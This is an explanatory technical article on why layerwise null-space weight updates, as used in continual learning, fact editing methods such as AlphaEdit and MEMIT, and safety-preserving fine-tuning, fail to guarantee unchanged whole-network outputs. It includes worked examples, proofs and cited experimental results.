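# Why layerwise null-space guarantees fail under multi-layer updates and input shift

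## What a null-space update protects

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and most layers multiply what they receive by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights. Changing the weights usually changes more of the network's behavior than intended. For example, a network that learns a new task tends to get worse at its old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A null-space update is one way to limit this damage. It changes a layer's weights only in directions that a chosen set of inputs does not use, so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same.

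Null-space updates have three main uses. The first is continual learning, where a network learns one task after another without access to the old data. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains image classifiers while removing from every weight change the directions that earlier tasks relied on. The second is fact editing, where a language model should give a new answer to one question and its old answers to everything else. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same projection to a direct rewrite of the model's weights. The third is safety-preserving fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts chat models to new tasks while trying to hold each layer's outputs on harmful prompts fixed, so that the models keep refusing them.

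All three rest on the layerwise guarantee, which is that a single layer's outputs on its stored inputs do not change. People who use the model care about the whole-network guarantee, which is that the network's final outputs on the protected prompts do not change. The layerwise guarantee can be proved in one line of algebra, but the whole-network guarantee follows from it only under further conditions, which practical methods tend to violate.

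### One linear layer

A linear layer takes a column vector x of d0 numbers and returns Wx, a vector of d1 numbers, where W is a matrix with d1 rows and d0 columns. An update adds a matrix Δ of the same shape:

(W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx

Changing a layer's weights from W to W + Δ changes its output on an input x by Δx. The stored inputs are a sample of inputs on which the outputs should stay fixed, and they form the columns of a matrix K0. If ΔK0 = 0, then (W + Δ)K0 = WK0, so the layer's output on every stored input is unchanged.

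The condition ΔK0 = 0 means that each row of Δ is perpendicular to every stored input. The rows of Δ therefore lie in the left null space of K0, though the literature on these methods usually drops the word "left". Δ also sends any weighted sum of stored inputs to zero, so a finite sample protects the whole subspace it spans. If the stored inputs span r dimensions, only d0 − r dimensions remain in which the layer can change, and if they span all d0, Δ must be zero.

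Ordinary training does not protect a layer's outputs on old inputs. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) starts from the fact that the gradient of the loss on one example has the form δxᵀ, where δ is an error vector and x is the example's input to the layer. A training step along this gradient changes the output on an old input k in proportion to xᵀk, the overlap between the two inputs, so the output changes unless x and k are perpendicular.

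### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, a layer might have two inputs, two outputs and the weights W = [2 0; 1 1], where the semicolon starts a new row. The only stored input is k = (1, 2), and an update must leave the layer's output on it, Wk = (2, 3), unchanged.

Suppose training on something new produces the candidate update Δ = [3 1; −1 3]. Then Δk = (5, 5), so adding Δ unchanged would move the output on k from (2, 3) to (7, 8).

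The direction that k does not use is the one perpendicular to it, (2, −1). Scale that vector to length one, multiply it by its own transpose, and the result is the projector

P = [0.8 −0.4; −0.4 0.2]

which sends k to zero: 0.8 − 0.8 in the top row, −0.4 + 0.4 in the bottom one. Multiplying the proposed update by P on the right gives ΔP = [2 −1; −2 1]. The discarded part, Δ − ΔP, is [1 2; 1 2], two copies of k stacked as rows, which is what removing the direction of k amounts to. The updated layer is W + ΔP = [4 −1; −1 2], and its output on k is (4 − 2, −1 + 4) = (2, 3), as before.

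For the input x = (2, 1), which was not stored, the original layer returns (4, 3) and the updated layer returns (7, 0). This change may have been the purpose of the update, but the arithmetic would be the same if someone had meant to protect x and forgotten to store it.

The update also leaves the output for (2, 4) unchanged, because that input is twice k and lies on the same line through the origin. Increasing the first coordinate of k by 0.1 gives (1.1, 2), and the update shifts the output for that input by (0.2, −0.2). The guarantee covers only the line through k and the origin, and the change in output grows in proportion to the input's distance from that line. A small departure from the line therefore causes a small error in this layer, but how much that error matters depends on what the following layers do with it.

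### Building the projector

In two dimensions one can spot the unused direction by eye. With thousands of dimensions and a hundred thousand stored inputs, the usual recipe goes through the matrix K0K0ᵀ, which has only d0 rows and d0 columns however many inputs went into it. This matrix is symmetric, so it has d0 mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u1, u2 and so on, each of length one, with eigenvalues μ1, μ2 and so on. Each eigenvalue has a concrete meaning:

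μi = uiᵀK0K0ᵀui = the sum, over all stored inputs k, of (kᵀui)²

Each eigenvalue of K0K0ᵀ is the total squared component of the stored inputs along its eigenvector ui. A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, so a zero eigenvalue means that no stored input has a component along ui. The directions with zero eigenvalues span the exact null space. K0K0ᵀ therefore has the same null space as K0, so it is safe to use in place of the much wider K0.

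Let P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its components along those directions and removes the rest. Therefore PK0 = 0, and ΔPK0 = 0 for any Δ. (Fang and colleagues describe P as acting on the columns of Δ, but multiplication from the right acts on the rows.) Since P depends only on the stored inputs, it can be computed once and reused for every later edit. In the example above, K0K0ᵀ = [1 2; 2 4] has eigenvalue 5 along (1, 2) and eigenvalue 0 along (2, −1), which gives the same P. In trained networks the eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused.

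The papers differ more in notation than in substance. Wang and colleagues write inputs as rows and put the weights on the right, so their condition is XΔw = 0, which becomes ΔK0 = 0 when transposed. They keep a running average of the covariance matrix across tasks, so they can discard the old data, and they project every step that the optimizer Adam proposes. Saha and colleagues store a basis M of the directions that old tasks use and subtract the gradient's component along them, which is equivalent to applying the projector I − MMᵀ. Zhang and colleagues collect activations on harmful prompts from benchmarks such as AdvBench and train a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product is added to the weights. They multiply this product by the projector P on the right, so the update becomes BAP, which maps those activations to zero however training changes A and B.

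*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reverses the safety method by storing inputs that represent general capabilities and projecting the safety training update. The projector works the same way in both cases. It protects whatever inputs went into K0, and people choose those inputs based on what they think matters.

### Where the edited matrix sits in a transformer

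Large language models are transformers, which contain more than linear layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, the hidden state h, which each layer changes in turn. Four parts of the transformer matter here.

Attention lets information move between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted mixture of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the hidden states. We write its output as a.

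The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix, W_out, to produce the output m.

Normalization, written γ, rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it.

The residual connection adds each block's output to the hidden state. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks before it.

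For layer l this comes to

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), with m(l) = W_out σ(W_in γ(h(l−1) + a(l)))

Some models, GPT-J among them, run attention and the feed-forward block side by side and leave a(l) out of the inner bracket.

Fact editors change the matrix W_out. In fact editing, its input, σ(W_in γ(...)), is called a key and its output a value. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. From here on, W means W_out and K0 is a stack of these keys. Multiplication by W_out is linear, so the algebra above applies to it exactly. The key, however, is not a linear function of the model's input, because it depends on all the layers below, a normalization and a nonlinear function.

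### Locate-then-edit: ROME and MEMIT

AlphaEdit modifies an older family of methods, called locate-then-edit, which find where a model recalls a fact and then rewrite the weights there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find that place. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements normally, with random noise on the subject's tokens, and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6, which is why editing focused on feed-forward matrices in the middle of the network.

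The editing method ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. To insert one fact, it replaces W with the matrix that has the least squared error on the old keys among those that map the new key exactly to the new value.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to insert thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, gives up the exact requirement. With the new keys in K1, the values wanted for them in V1, and the existing values of the old keys in V0, it chooses Δ to minimize

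‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) has convenient names for the two halves, memorization for the term with K1 and preservation for the term with K0, and treats ROME and MEMIT as variants of one objective that differ in how strictly they enforce memorization.

The solution takes three steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W + Δ)(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ) = V0K0ᵀ + V1K1ᵀ. Meng and colleagues then assume that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, so that WK0K0ᵀ = V0K0ᵀ, and subtract this from both sides. Writing R = V1 − WK1 for the gap between the wanted values and the current ones, what remains is

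Δ = RK1ᵀ(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody has a list of everything a model memorized in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate K0K0ᵀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, with λ at 15,000 for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Raising λ preserved unrelated facts better but made the edited model worse at learning new ones, and the combined score peaked near λ = 10,000. MEMIT therefore treats preservation as a penalty weighted by λ. When V0 is what the layer returned before the edit, the preservation term reduces to ‖ΔK0‖², which is the leakage, the change an update makes to the outputs on the stored inputs. In terms of the eigenvectors, it equals the sum of μi‖Δui‖². MEMIT may move the weights in any direction, but the penalty is greater in directions where the stored inputs are large.

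MEMIT also edits several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It computes a target hidden state for the last of these layers, and each layer, in ascending order, supplies an equal share of the remaining distance to that target. It recomputes the keys after each layer's edit because editing one layer changes the inputs to all the layers above it. The scheme remains current, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it for a different kind of language model, with the same recomputation after every layer. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also describes MEMIT as splitting the remaining distance evenly.

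### AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues object to the trade-off itself. If every edit weighs new facts against old ones, then over a long run of edits the old ones lose. They delete the preservation term and put the projected update ΔP in place of Δ, which leaves

‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖²

to minimize. The term ‖ΔP‖² keeps the update small. The matrix Kp holds the keys of facts that earlier edits in the same sequence inserted, so ‖ΔPKp‖² discourages the new edit from undoing them. It only discourages: earlier edits get a penalty of the old MEMIT kind, while the stored inputs get the projector.

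The solution, next to MEMIT's with the same Kp term added, is

AlphaEdit: RK1ᵀP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT: RK1ᵀ(KpKpᵀ + K1K1ᵀ + K0K0ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit's formula still gives zero on K0, even though P is no longer at the right-hand end. With A = KpKpᵀ + K1K1ᵀ, the identity P(AP + I)⁻¹ = (PA + I)⁻¹P moves the projector P to that end, and PK0 = 0.

The two-dimensional layer shows how MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ. Let the new fact be that x = (2, 1) should map to (7, 0), with k = (1, 2) stored as before and no earlier edits. MEMIT's formula returns the update [2 −1; −2 1], the same matrix that the projection produced earlier. It maps x exactly to the target and leaves the output on k unchanged. AlphaEdit returns that matrix multiplied by 9/14. This also leaves the output on k unchanged, but it moves the output on x only 64% of the way to the target, because the ‖ΔP‖² term shrinks the update.

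If the new key has a component along a direction that the stored inputs leave completely free, plain least squares already protects the stored outputs. MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ when the stored inputs occupy every direction at least slightly. MEMIT then penalizes changes along each direction according to its eigenvalue, whereas AlphaEdit forbids changes along directions with eigenvalues above its cutoff and penalizes changes along the rest equally. This restriction limits how much AlphaEdit can learn. For a single new key k1 with no earlier edits, the share of the intended change that it achieves in one layer is ‖Pk1‖²/(1 + ‖Pk1‖²), so an edit has little effect if its key lies almost entirely in the protected directions.

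AlphaEdit describes K0 as the encoding of 100,000 subject–relation–object triplets chosen at random from Wikipedia, and cites MEMIT for the procedure. MEMIT follows ROME. According to the ROME appendix, Meng and colleagues ran randomly selected Wikipedia articles through the model and collected the key at every token, not just at subject names, until they had 100,000 vectors. If AlphaEdit uses the same procedure, K0 is a sample of how the model processes encyclopedia prose rather than a list of facts. It would represent computer code, conversation or the refusal of a harmful request only to the extent that those use the same directions.

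Fang and colleagues claim more for AlphaEdit than they derive. They state in the abstract that the projection provably keeps the edited model's output unchanged on preserved knowledge, but they derive only (W + ΔP)K0 = WK0, which covers one matrix and one set of inputs. In their own experiments, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, but accuracy on unrelated predictions still fell well below its level before editing. They made 2,000 sequential edits to Meta's eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. Efficacy, the share of edits that took effect, was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Specificity, the share of unrelated predictions that stayed correct, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, specificity fell from 83.1% to 75.5% with AlphaEdit.

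Some of that loss can occur even when the layerwise guarantee holds. CounterFact takes its specificity prompts from subjects that resemble the edited one, such as the Louvre for the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because their internal representations are close to the edited subject's and so are the most susceptible to unintended changes. The keys for these prompts can have a sizeable component in the directions that P does not project out, and the projected update then changes the output on them as it did on (2, 1).

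## When the guarantee holds for the whole network

A network's final outputs on earlier data can stay exactly the same even when many layers change at once. This holds if each update leaves its layer's outputs on the stored inputs from that data exactly unchanged, and if a few further conditions are met. Wang and colleagues proved this as Lemma 1 of their continual-learning paper. Each step of the proof depends on a condition that a practical method can fail to meet.

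### The proof, layer by layer

Suppose a network has L linear layers, each followed by a fixed nonlinear function, and K0(l) denotes the inputs that layer l receives when the old data X passes through the network before any new training. Training on a new task then changes all L weight matrices over many steps. According to the lemma, if the update Δ(l) to each layer's weights satisfies Δ(l)K0(l) = 0 at every step, then each layer still receives K0(l) when X passes through, and the network's output on X does not change.

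Wang and colleagues start with a single training step. The first layer's input is the data X, which weight changes cannot alter. Its output after the step is (W(1) + Δ(1))X = W(1)X, the same as before. Any nonlinear function applied to this output also returns the same values as before, so the second layer still receives K0(2). The constraint on Δ(2) applies to exactly these inputs, so the second layer's output is also unchanged, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

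The rest of the proof is by induction on training steps. After the first step, every layer receives the same inputs as before, so the null spaces computed at the start remain correct for the second step, and by the same argument for every later step.

The two-dimensional layer from the previous section can serve as the first layer of a small network. Its weights changed from [2 0; 1 1] to [4 −1; −1 2], and its output on the stored input (1, 2) stayed at (2, 3). Let a ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, follow this layer, and let the second layer be [1 1], so that the network returns 2 + 3 = 5. An update to the second layer must have no effect on (2, 3), and [3 −2] qualifies because 6 − 6 = 0. The new second layer is [4 −1], so the network still returns 8 − 3 = 5 on (1, 2), although its output on (2, 1), which was not stored, has gone from 7 to 28.

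The proof holds for updates of any size, because a linear layer's output for a fixed input changes by exactly Δk, with no remainder. Constraints based on the gradient of the old loss are weaker, because a gradient describes the loss only for very small steps. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Let the old loss be half the squared distance from the origin. At the point (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 0), so a step of (0, 0.1) is perpendicular to the gradient and seems harmless. Eight such steps without recomputing the gradient lead to (1, 0.8) and raise the loss from 0.5 to 0.82.

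Ma and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they fine-tuned language models with a constraint of this kind. All 8,192 updates satisfied it, yet Mistral-7B kept only about 4% of the answers it had given correctly before. (The test set was small, at 23 questions.)

Lemma 1 also extends to a series of tasks. Wang and colleagues record each task's inputs just after the network has learned that task. If later updates have no effect on those inputs, the inputs themselves never change, so the records from the first task are still accurate after the tenth. So in the exact case, their running covariance matrix stays valid without the old data.

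### The conditions as a checklist

The proof gives five things to check:

1. Every parameter that changes is under a constraint, including biases and normalization parameters.
2. Each layer's null space is exact.
3. The inputs to the network are the ones that produced the stored inputs.
4. The stored inputs cover every token that influences the protected output.
5. The constraint applies to the update that the weights actually receive.

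These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, doubling the first layer's weights in the small network and halving the second layer's would change every hidden value but leave every output unchanged. A method that fails the checklist may therefore still preserve behavior, but someone has to measure the outputs to find out.

**Changed parameters.** The lemma's network has no biases. A bias is a vector b that a layer adds to its output, giving Wx + b, so changing b shifts the output by the same amount on every input. Suppose that training adds 1 to the first entry of the first layer's bias in the small network. The second layer then receives (3, 3) instead of (2, 3). It would return 6 with its old weights but returns 9 with its new weights [4 −1], so most of the error comes from the second layer's update, even though that update satisfied its own constraint exactly. One remedy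 is to freeze the biases. Another is to append a 1 to every stored input and treat b as an extra column of W, so that the same projection applies to changes in b.

A normalization layer with frozen parameters is a fixed function, so the proof still holds. Wang and colleagues use batch normalization in their image classifiers but only penalize changes to its parameters instead of freezing them, so their method does not quite meet the conditions of their lemma. They do freeze each task's final classifier once the network has learned the task.

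*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) constrains the attention and feed-forward matrices of language models but lets the optimizer change normalization parameters and embeddings freely. If the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, change, then so do the first layer's inputs, and the proof fails because it assumes those inputs stay fixed. The method also protects the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, rather than a set of stored inputs, so it gives a different kind of guarantee.

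**Exact null spaces.** Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues use the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Their classifiers still forgot a little. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points over ten tasks from the image collection CIFAR-100, and by 6.05 points over 25 tasks from TinyImageNet. It is hard to say how much of this loss the approximation caused, because the batch normalization parameters also changed and the test images were not the stored ones. The next section covers the size of the approximation.

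A single layer's guarantee covers every weighted sum of its stored inputs, but a whole network's does not. Suppose a first layer maps the only stored input k to (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Because −k is a multiple of k, the guarantee also protects the first layer's output on −k, which is (−1, 1). ReLU turns that output into (0, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0). Adding [0 1] to the second layer's weights therefore leaves its output on (1, 0) unchanged but changes its output on (0, 1) by 1. A new prompt, even one that resembles the stored prompts, has the exact guarantee only if its inputs at every changed layer lie in the span of that layer's stored inputs.

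A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of an image, so Wang and colleagues treat each patch as a separate input. Likewise, a transformer layer applies the same weights to every token, and attention then lets earlier tokens affect later ones. Keeping the output at the last token fixed therefore requires the null-space constraint to cover the inputs at every token that output depends on, in every changed layer.

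Practical methods store much less than that. In *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, Wang, Su and Ma (2026) trained on tasks of 4,000 to 10,000 examples each, kept at most 128 token vectors per layer and task, and protected between 4 and 20 directions per layer. They therefore claim protection only for those directions.

### The update the weights actually receive

The fifth condition is easy to violate by accident, because the optimizer can alter an update after the projection. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size.

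With a single output and the stored input (1, 1), the update (1, −1) does not change the output, since 1 − 1 = 0. If past gradients were twice as large for the second weight as for the first, Adam halves the second entry relative to the first. The update becomes (1, −0.5), so the output on the stored input changes by 0.5.

The size of this error depends on how uneven the scaling is. For a similar constraint, *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives a bound equal to the product of the averaged gradient's length, the protected vector's length, and the largest gap between any weight's scaling factor and the average factor. In the example, both lengths are √2 and the scaling factors are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from their average. The bound is therefore 0.5, which equals the actual error.

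A running average of projected gradients does not break the guarantee as long as the projector stays the same, because the average is also in the null space. If the projector changes at the start of a new task and the optimizer keeps its old average, that average may point in directions that are now protected. Wang, Su and Ma avoid this by starting a new optimizer for each task.

Weight decay also changes a layer's outputs on its stored inputs, even if every gradient update is perfectly projected. AdamW shrinks every weight at each step, which shrinks those outputs by the same proportion. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step removes one part in a million, so the outputs are about 1% smaller after 10,000 steps.

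The simplest remedy is to project last. Let the optimizer take its full step from W_old to W_raw, then keep only the permitted part of the change:

W_new = W_old + (W_raw − W_old)P

In the example, projecting the optimizer's update turns (1, −0.5) into (0.75, −0.75), which again has no effect on (1, 1). It also removes whatever weight decay and old running averages contributed in the protected directions. Adam-NSCL, by Wang and colleagues, works this way. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) projects before AdamW and, partly for that reason, does not claim exact preservation.

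Changing the optimizer can also preserve the guarantee. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW so that all weights in a row share one scaling factor. Each row of the update then keeps its direction, so a row perpendicular to the stored inputs stays perpendicular. Weight decay in this method also keeps the update in the permitted subspace, but only because the weights already lie there, which is not true of an ordinary pretrained matrix.

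Chavan and colleagues measured how much the order matters. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 60 Adam steps on eight easy completions such as "The capital of France is", then checked its loss on four unrelated sentences.

| What they projected | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
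| The applied update | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting only the gradient left most of the weight change in the protected directions. Surprisingly, projecting both (last row) kept the weight change out of those directions but did more damage than projecting the gradient alone. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to badly scaled steps, since Adam then sets its step sizes from the projected gradients only. The unrelated sentences were not stored inputs, so no constraint in this experiment guaranteed anything about them.

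Ma and colleagues got better results with the opposite order, projecting before Adam. In their main comparison, this kept 97.8% of the old answers, while projecting after Adam kept 7.1% and using no constraint kept 5.4%. The result does not contradict Lemma 1, because they use the first-order constraint on the old loss, which does not guarantee unchanged outputs even when enforced exactly. With projection before Adam, the share of old answers kept was down to 29.9% after 16 of the 128 updates and recovered later, whereas under Lemma 1 the outputs would not have changed at any step.

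Low-rank adapters add another way to constrain the wrong thing. Training usually changes both factors of the adapter's product BA. If they start at B0 and A0 and change by ΔB and ΔA, the product changes by

B0ΔA + ΔB·A0 + ΔB·ΔA

If ΔA has no effect on a stored input k, the first and third terms vanish on k, but ΔB·A0k remains. Wang, Su and Ma tested this on Qwen3-8B by measuring the adapter's effect on the protected directions relative to the size of its whole change. Projecting only the gradient of A gave 19.1%. Projecting the applied change to A as well gave 16.4%, and freezing B instead gave 15.3%. Projecting the applied change and freezing B together gave 0.005%.

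Forgetting also fell, from 2.47 to 0.86 percentage points, but the network learned the new tasks slightly less well, and final average accuracy barely changed (80.38% to 80.45%). A fresh adapter is an easier solution. Its B starts at zero, so projecting A at the start doesn't change the network, and B can then change freely as long as A stays in the null space. Multiplying the whole product by P, as Zhang and colleagues do in their safety method, has the same effect.

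### From AlphaEdit's equation to its claim

Fang and colleagues prove that one matrix keeps its outputs on K0, but they claim the same for the whole edited model. The induction proof can extend the result to the whole model if its conditions hold, and AlphaEdit already meets some of them. In LLaMA-3, it changes only the W_out matrices of layers 4 to 8. It also computes each update from a formula and adds it directly to the weights, so no optimizer can alter the update.

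The guarantee needs two more assumptions to hold for the whole network. For a given question, the key of every token at every edited layer must lie in the span of that layer's stored keys, and each layer's projector must use the exact null space of those keys. Nothing changes below layer 4, so layer 4 computes the same keys for the question as before, and its edited matrix returns the same outputs. The edits don't change the residual connection, attention or normalization, so layer 5 also computes the same keys. The same reasoning applies through layer 8 and the frozen layers above it, so the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible next token. If the answer is several tokens long, the keys of the generated tokens must also lie in the span, because those tokens become part of the input.

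Under these assumptions, the keys for the question never change, so the answer would be the same after 2,000 edits as after one.

Fang and colleagues do not show that either assumption holds. Their cutoff makes the null space approximate, and a random sample of Wikipedia may not span the keys of a given question, so the claim does not follow from the equation.

### When no common direction is left

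Even a method that meets all five conditions can run out of allowed update directions. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) study a learner restricted to weights that are optimal for every earlier task. For linear regression, this means that each update must lie in the null space of every earlier task. They show that several layerwise methods, including Adam-NSCL, approximate this rule at each layer of a deep network.

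The set of permitted directions can shrink with each task but never grow. In two dimensions, a task with the input (1, 2) leaves only the direction (2, −1) free, and a task with the input (2, 1) leaves only (1, −2) free. The lines along these directions meet only at the origin, so after both tasks the only update that satisfies both constraints exactly is zero. A single task has the same effect if its inputs span the whole space.

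Peng and colleagues also assume that a single set of weights solves all the tasks. In their example of what happens otherwise, the first task requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 1), the second requires an output of 2 on the same input, and the learner keeps the first answer forever. Fact editing runs into this conflict whenever the stored text contains the fact to be changed. The key of that fact is then one of the stored keys, so the edit has no effect.

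Wang and colleagues prove that a projected step never points against the step Adam proposed, but their proof allows the projected step to be zero. They report that it was not zero in their experiments and that the networks kept learning. However, their method also allows updates in directions where the old inputs have small components, so the networks had more room to learn than an exact null space would have given them.

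## Choosing the cutoff for an approximate null space

In a large sample of stored inputs, there is rarely a direction along which every input has a component of exactly zero. Practical methods therefore also include directions along which the components are small, and the cutoff sets how small they must be. A high cutoff lets an update change the layer's outputs on the stored inputs, while a low one can leave too few directions for the update to make its intended change.

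### Why the exact null space is usually empty

A direction is in the exact null space only if one fixed weighted sum of the layer's input entries is zero for every token in the sample. Nothing in a trained transformer forces this. Each input that lies even slightly outside the span of the earlier ones adds a dimension to that span. These inputs, called keys, have 14,336 entries in LLaMA-3 8B, and AlphaEdit samples 100,000 of them, about seven times the minimum needed to span the space.

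In the two-dimensional layer, the direction (2, −1) was free when k = (1, 2) was the only stored input. Adding the near-duplicate (1.1, 2) changes K0K0ᵀ to [2.21 4.2; 4.2 8], whose eigenvalues are about 10.2 and 0.0039. Neither is zero, so only a zero update leaves both outputs exactly unchanged. With a cutoff of 0.01, the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue still counts as free.

A small sample leaves an exact null space. Wang, Su and Ma keep 128 token vectors for each layer and task, too few to span thousands of dimensions. But the zero eigenvalues reflect the sample's small size, and more text from the same source would probably have components along many of those null directions.

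### How much one update can leak

Let τ be the cutoff, so that P keeps the eigenvectors of K0K0ᵀ with eigenvalues up to τ and removes the rest. Only the kept directions then contribute to the squared leakage:

‖ΔPK0‖² = the sum, over the kept directions, of μi‖Δui‖²

Every μi in this sum is at most τ. The kept directions are perpendicular and have length one, so the terms ‖Δui‖² add up to ‖ΔP‖². Therefore

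‖ΔPK0‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

In the two-dimensional example, the candidate update [3 1; −1 3] stretches every vector by √10, so ‖ΔP‖² = 10. The bound is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the actual squared leakage is 0.0039 × 10 = 0.039. The leakage equals the bound only if the whole update lies along directions whose eigenvalues equal the cutoff. Anyone who still has K0K0ᵀ can compute the exact leakage from the sum above.

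A more realistic case has a cutoff of 0.02 and an update with a norm ‖ΔP‖ of 10. The squared leakage is at most 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the total leakage over all stored inputs is at most about 1.41. With 100,000 stored inputs, the root-mean-square change per output vector is at most 0.0045, which is tiny unless the layer's outputs are also very small.

The bound has two factors, the cutoff and the size of the update, and a method can reduce leakage by lowering either. The bound covers only a single update, and leakage can build up over a long series of edits.

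### Summed or averaged eigenvalues

The same cutoff gives much weaker protection if K0K0ᵀ is averaged over the n stored inputs. Averaging divides every eigenvalue by n, so a cutoff of 0.02 on the averaged matrix equals a cutoff of 0.02n on K0K0ᵀ itself. With 100,000 inputs, the bound on the squared leakage rises from 2 to 200,000, and the root-mean-square change per output can reach 1.41 instead of 0.0045. Whether that matters depends on how large the layer's outputs normally are.

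Averaging can also hide rare inputs. Suppose that one key in 100,000 has a component of 40 along some direction and that all the others have none. The summed eigenvalue is 1,600, but the averaged one is 0.016, which is below the cutoff. The method then treats the direction as part of the null space, although an update along it could greatly change the output for that one key.

AlphaEdit writes K0K0ᵀ as a sum, but the MEMIT procedure it cites for collecting K0 computes an average and then multiplies it by λ.

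Published measurements also suggest that the cutoff applies to an average over keys rather than a sum. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined AlphaEdit's default projector on the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B and found only a few dozen directions above the cutoff. If the eigenvalues were sums, the other 14,000 or so, each at most 0.02, would add up to less than 290 over all 100,000 keys. The keys' average squared length in the permitted directions would then be below 0.003. By the formula ‖Pk1‖²/(1 + ‖Pk1‖²), an edit with such a key would achieve about 0.3% of its intended change in a layer. Yet nearly all AlphaEdit edits take effect, so the cutoff must apply to an average unless the edited keys are far larger than the stored ones.

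### Three rules for setting the cutoff

AlphaEdit uses a fixed cutoff of 0.01. This is simple, but the cutoff's effect depends on the scale of the keys. Doubling every key quadruples every eigenvalue, so the same cutoff can be strict in one layer and loose in another.

Wang and colleagues set the cutoff for each layer at *a* times the smallest singular value of the averaged covariance matrix, which is also its smallest eigenvalue. They used *a* = 10 in two of their main experiments and *a* = 30 in the third. Rescaling the inputs, or summing instead of averaging, multiplies the singular values and the cutoff by the same factor, so neither affects which directions count as free.

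This rule is weak because it depends entirely on the smallest singular value. In one late layer of their CIFAR-100 network, the singular values range from about 100 to 0.00000002. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a value that small relative to the largest may be little more than rounding error.

To check their choice, Wang and colleagues calculated R, the sum of the eigenvalues in the approximate null space divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. With a = 50, R ranged from 0.000003 to 0.023 across the layers of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, and they concluded that the approximation was reasonable.

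R understates the size of the unprotected part of the stored inputs because it is a ratio of squared lengths, ‖PK0‖²/‖K0‖². When R is 0.023, the unprotected part has about 15% of the stored inputs' root-mean-square length. The leakage is at most ‖ΔP‖ × √R × ‖K0‖, and this bound shrinks with the square root of R.

Saha and colleagues limit this proportion directly by protecting the smallest number of directions that together hold at least a share ε of the stored inputs' total squared length. R is therefore at most 1 − ε. They chose values of ε between 0.95 and 1. When ε is 0.97, the unprotected part can still have up to about 17% of the inputs' root-mean-square length.

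This energy threshold also gives the same result for sums and averages. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) applies it to the layers that pass image features to a language model. But because the threshold depends on totals over the whole sample, it can miss a rare input, just as an averaged cutoff can.

### How much the projector contributes to AlphaEdit

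AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in its projector and its penalty ‖ΔP‖² on the size of the update. Fang and colleagues credit the projector for the improvement. Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately and concluded that the penalty accounts for most of it.

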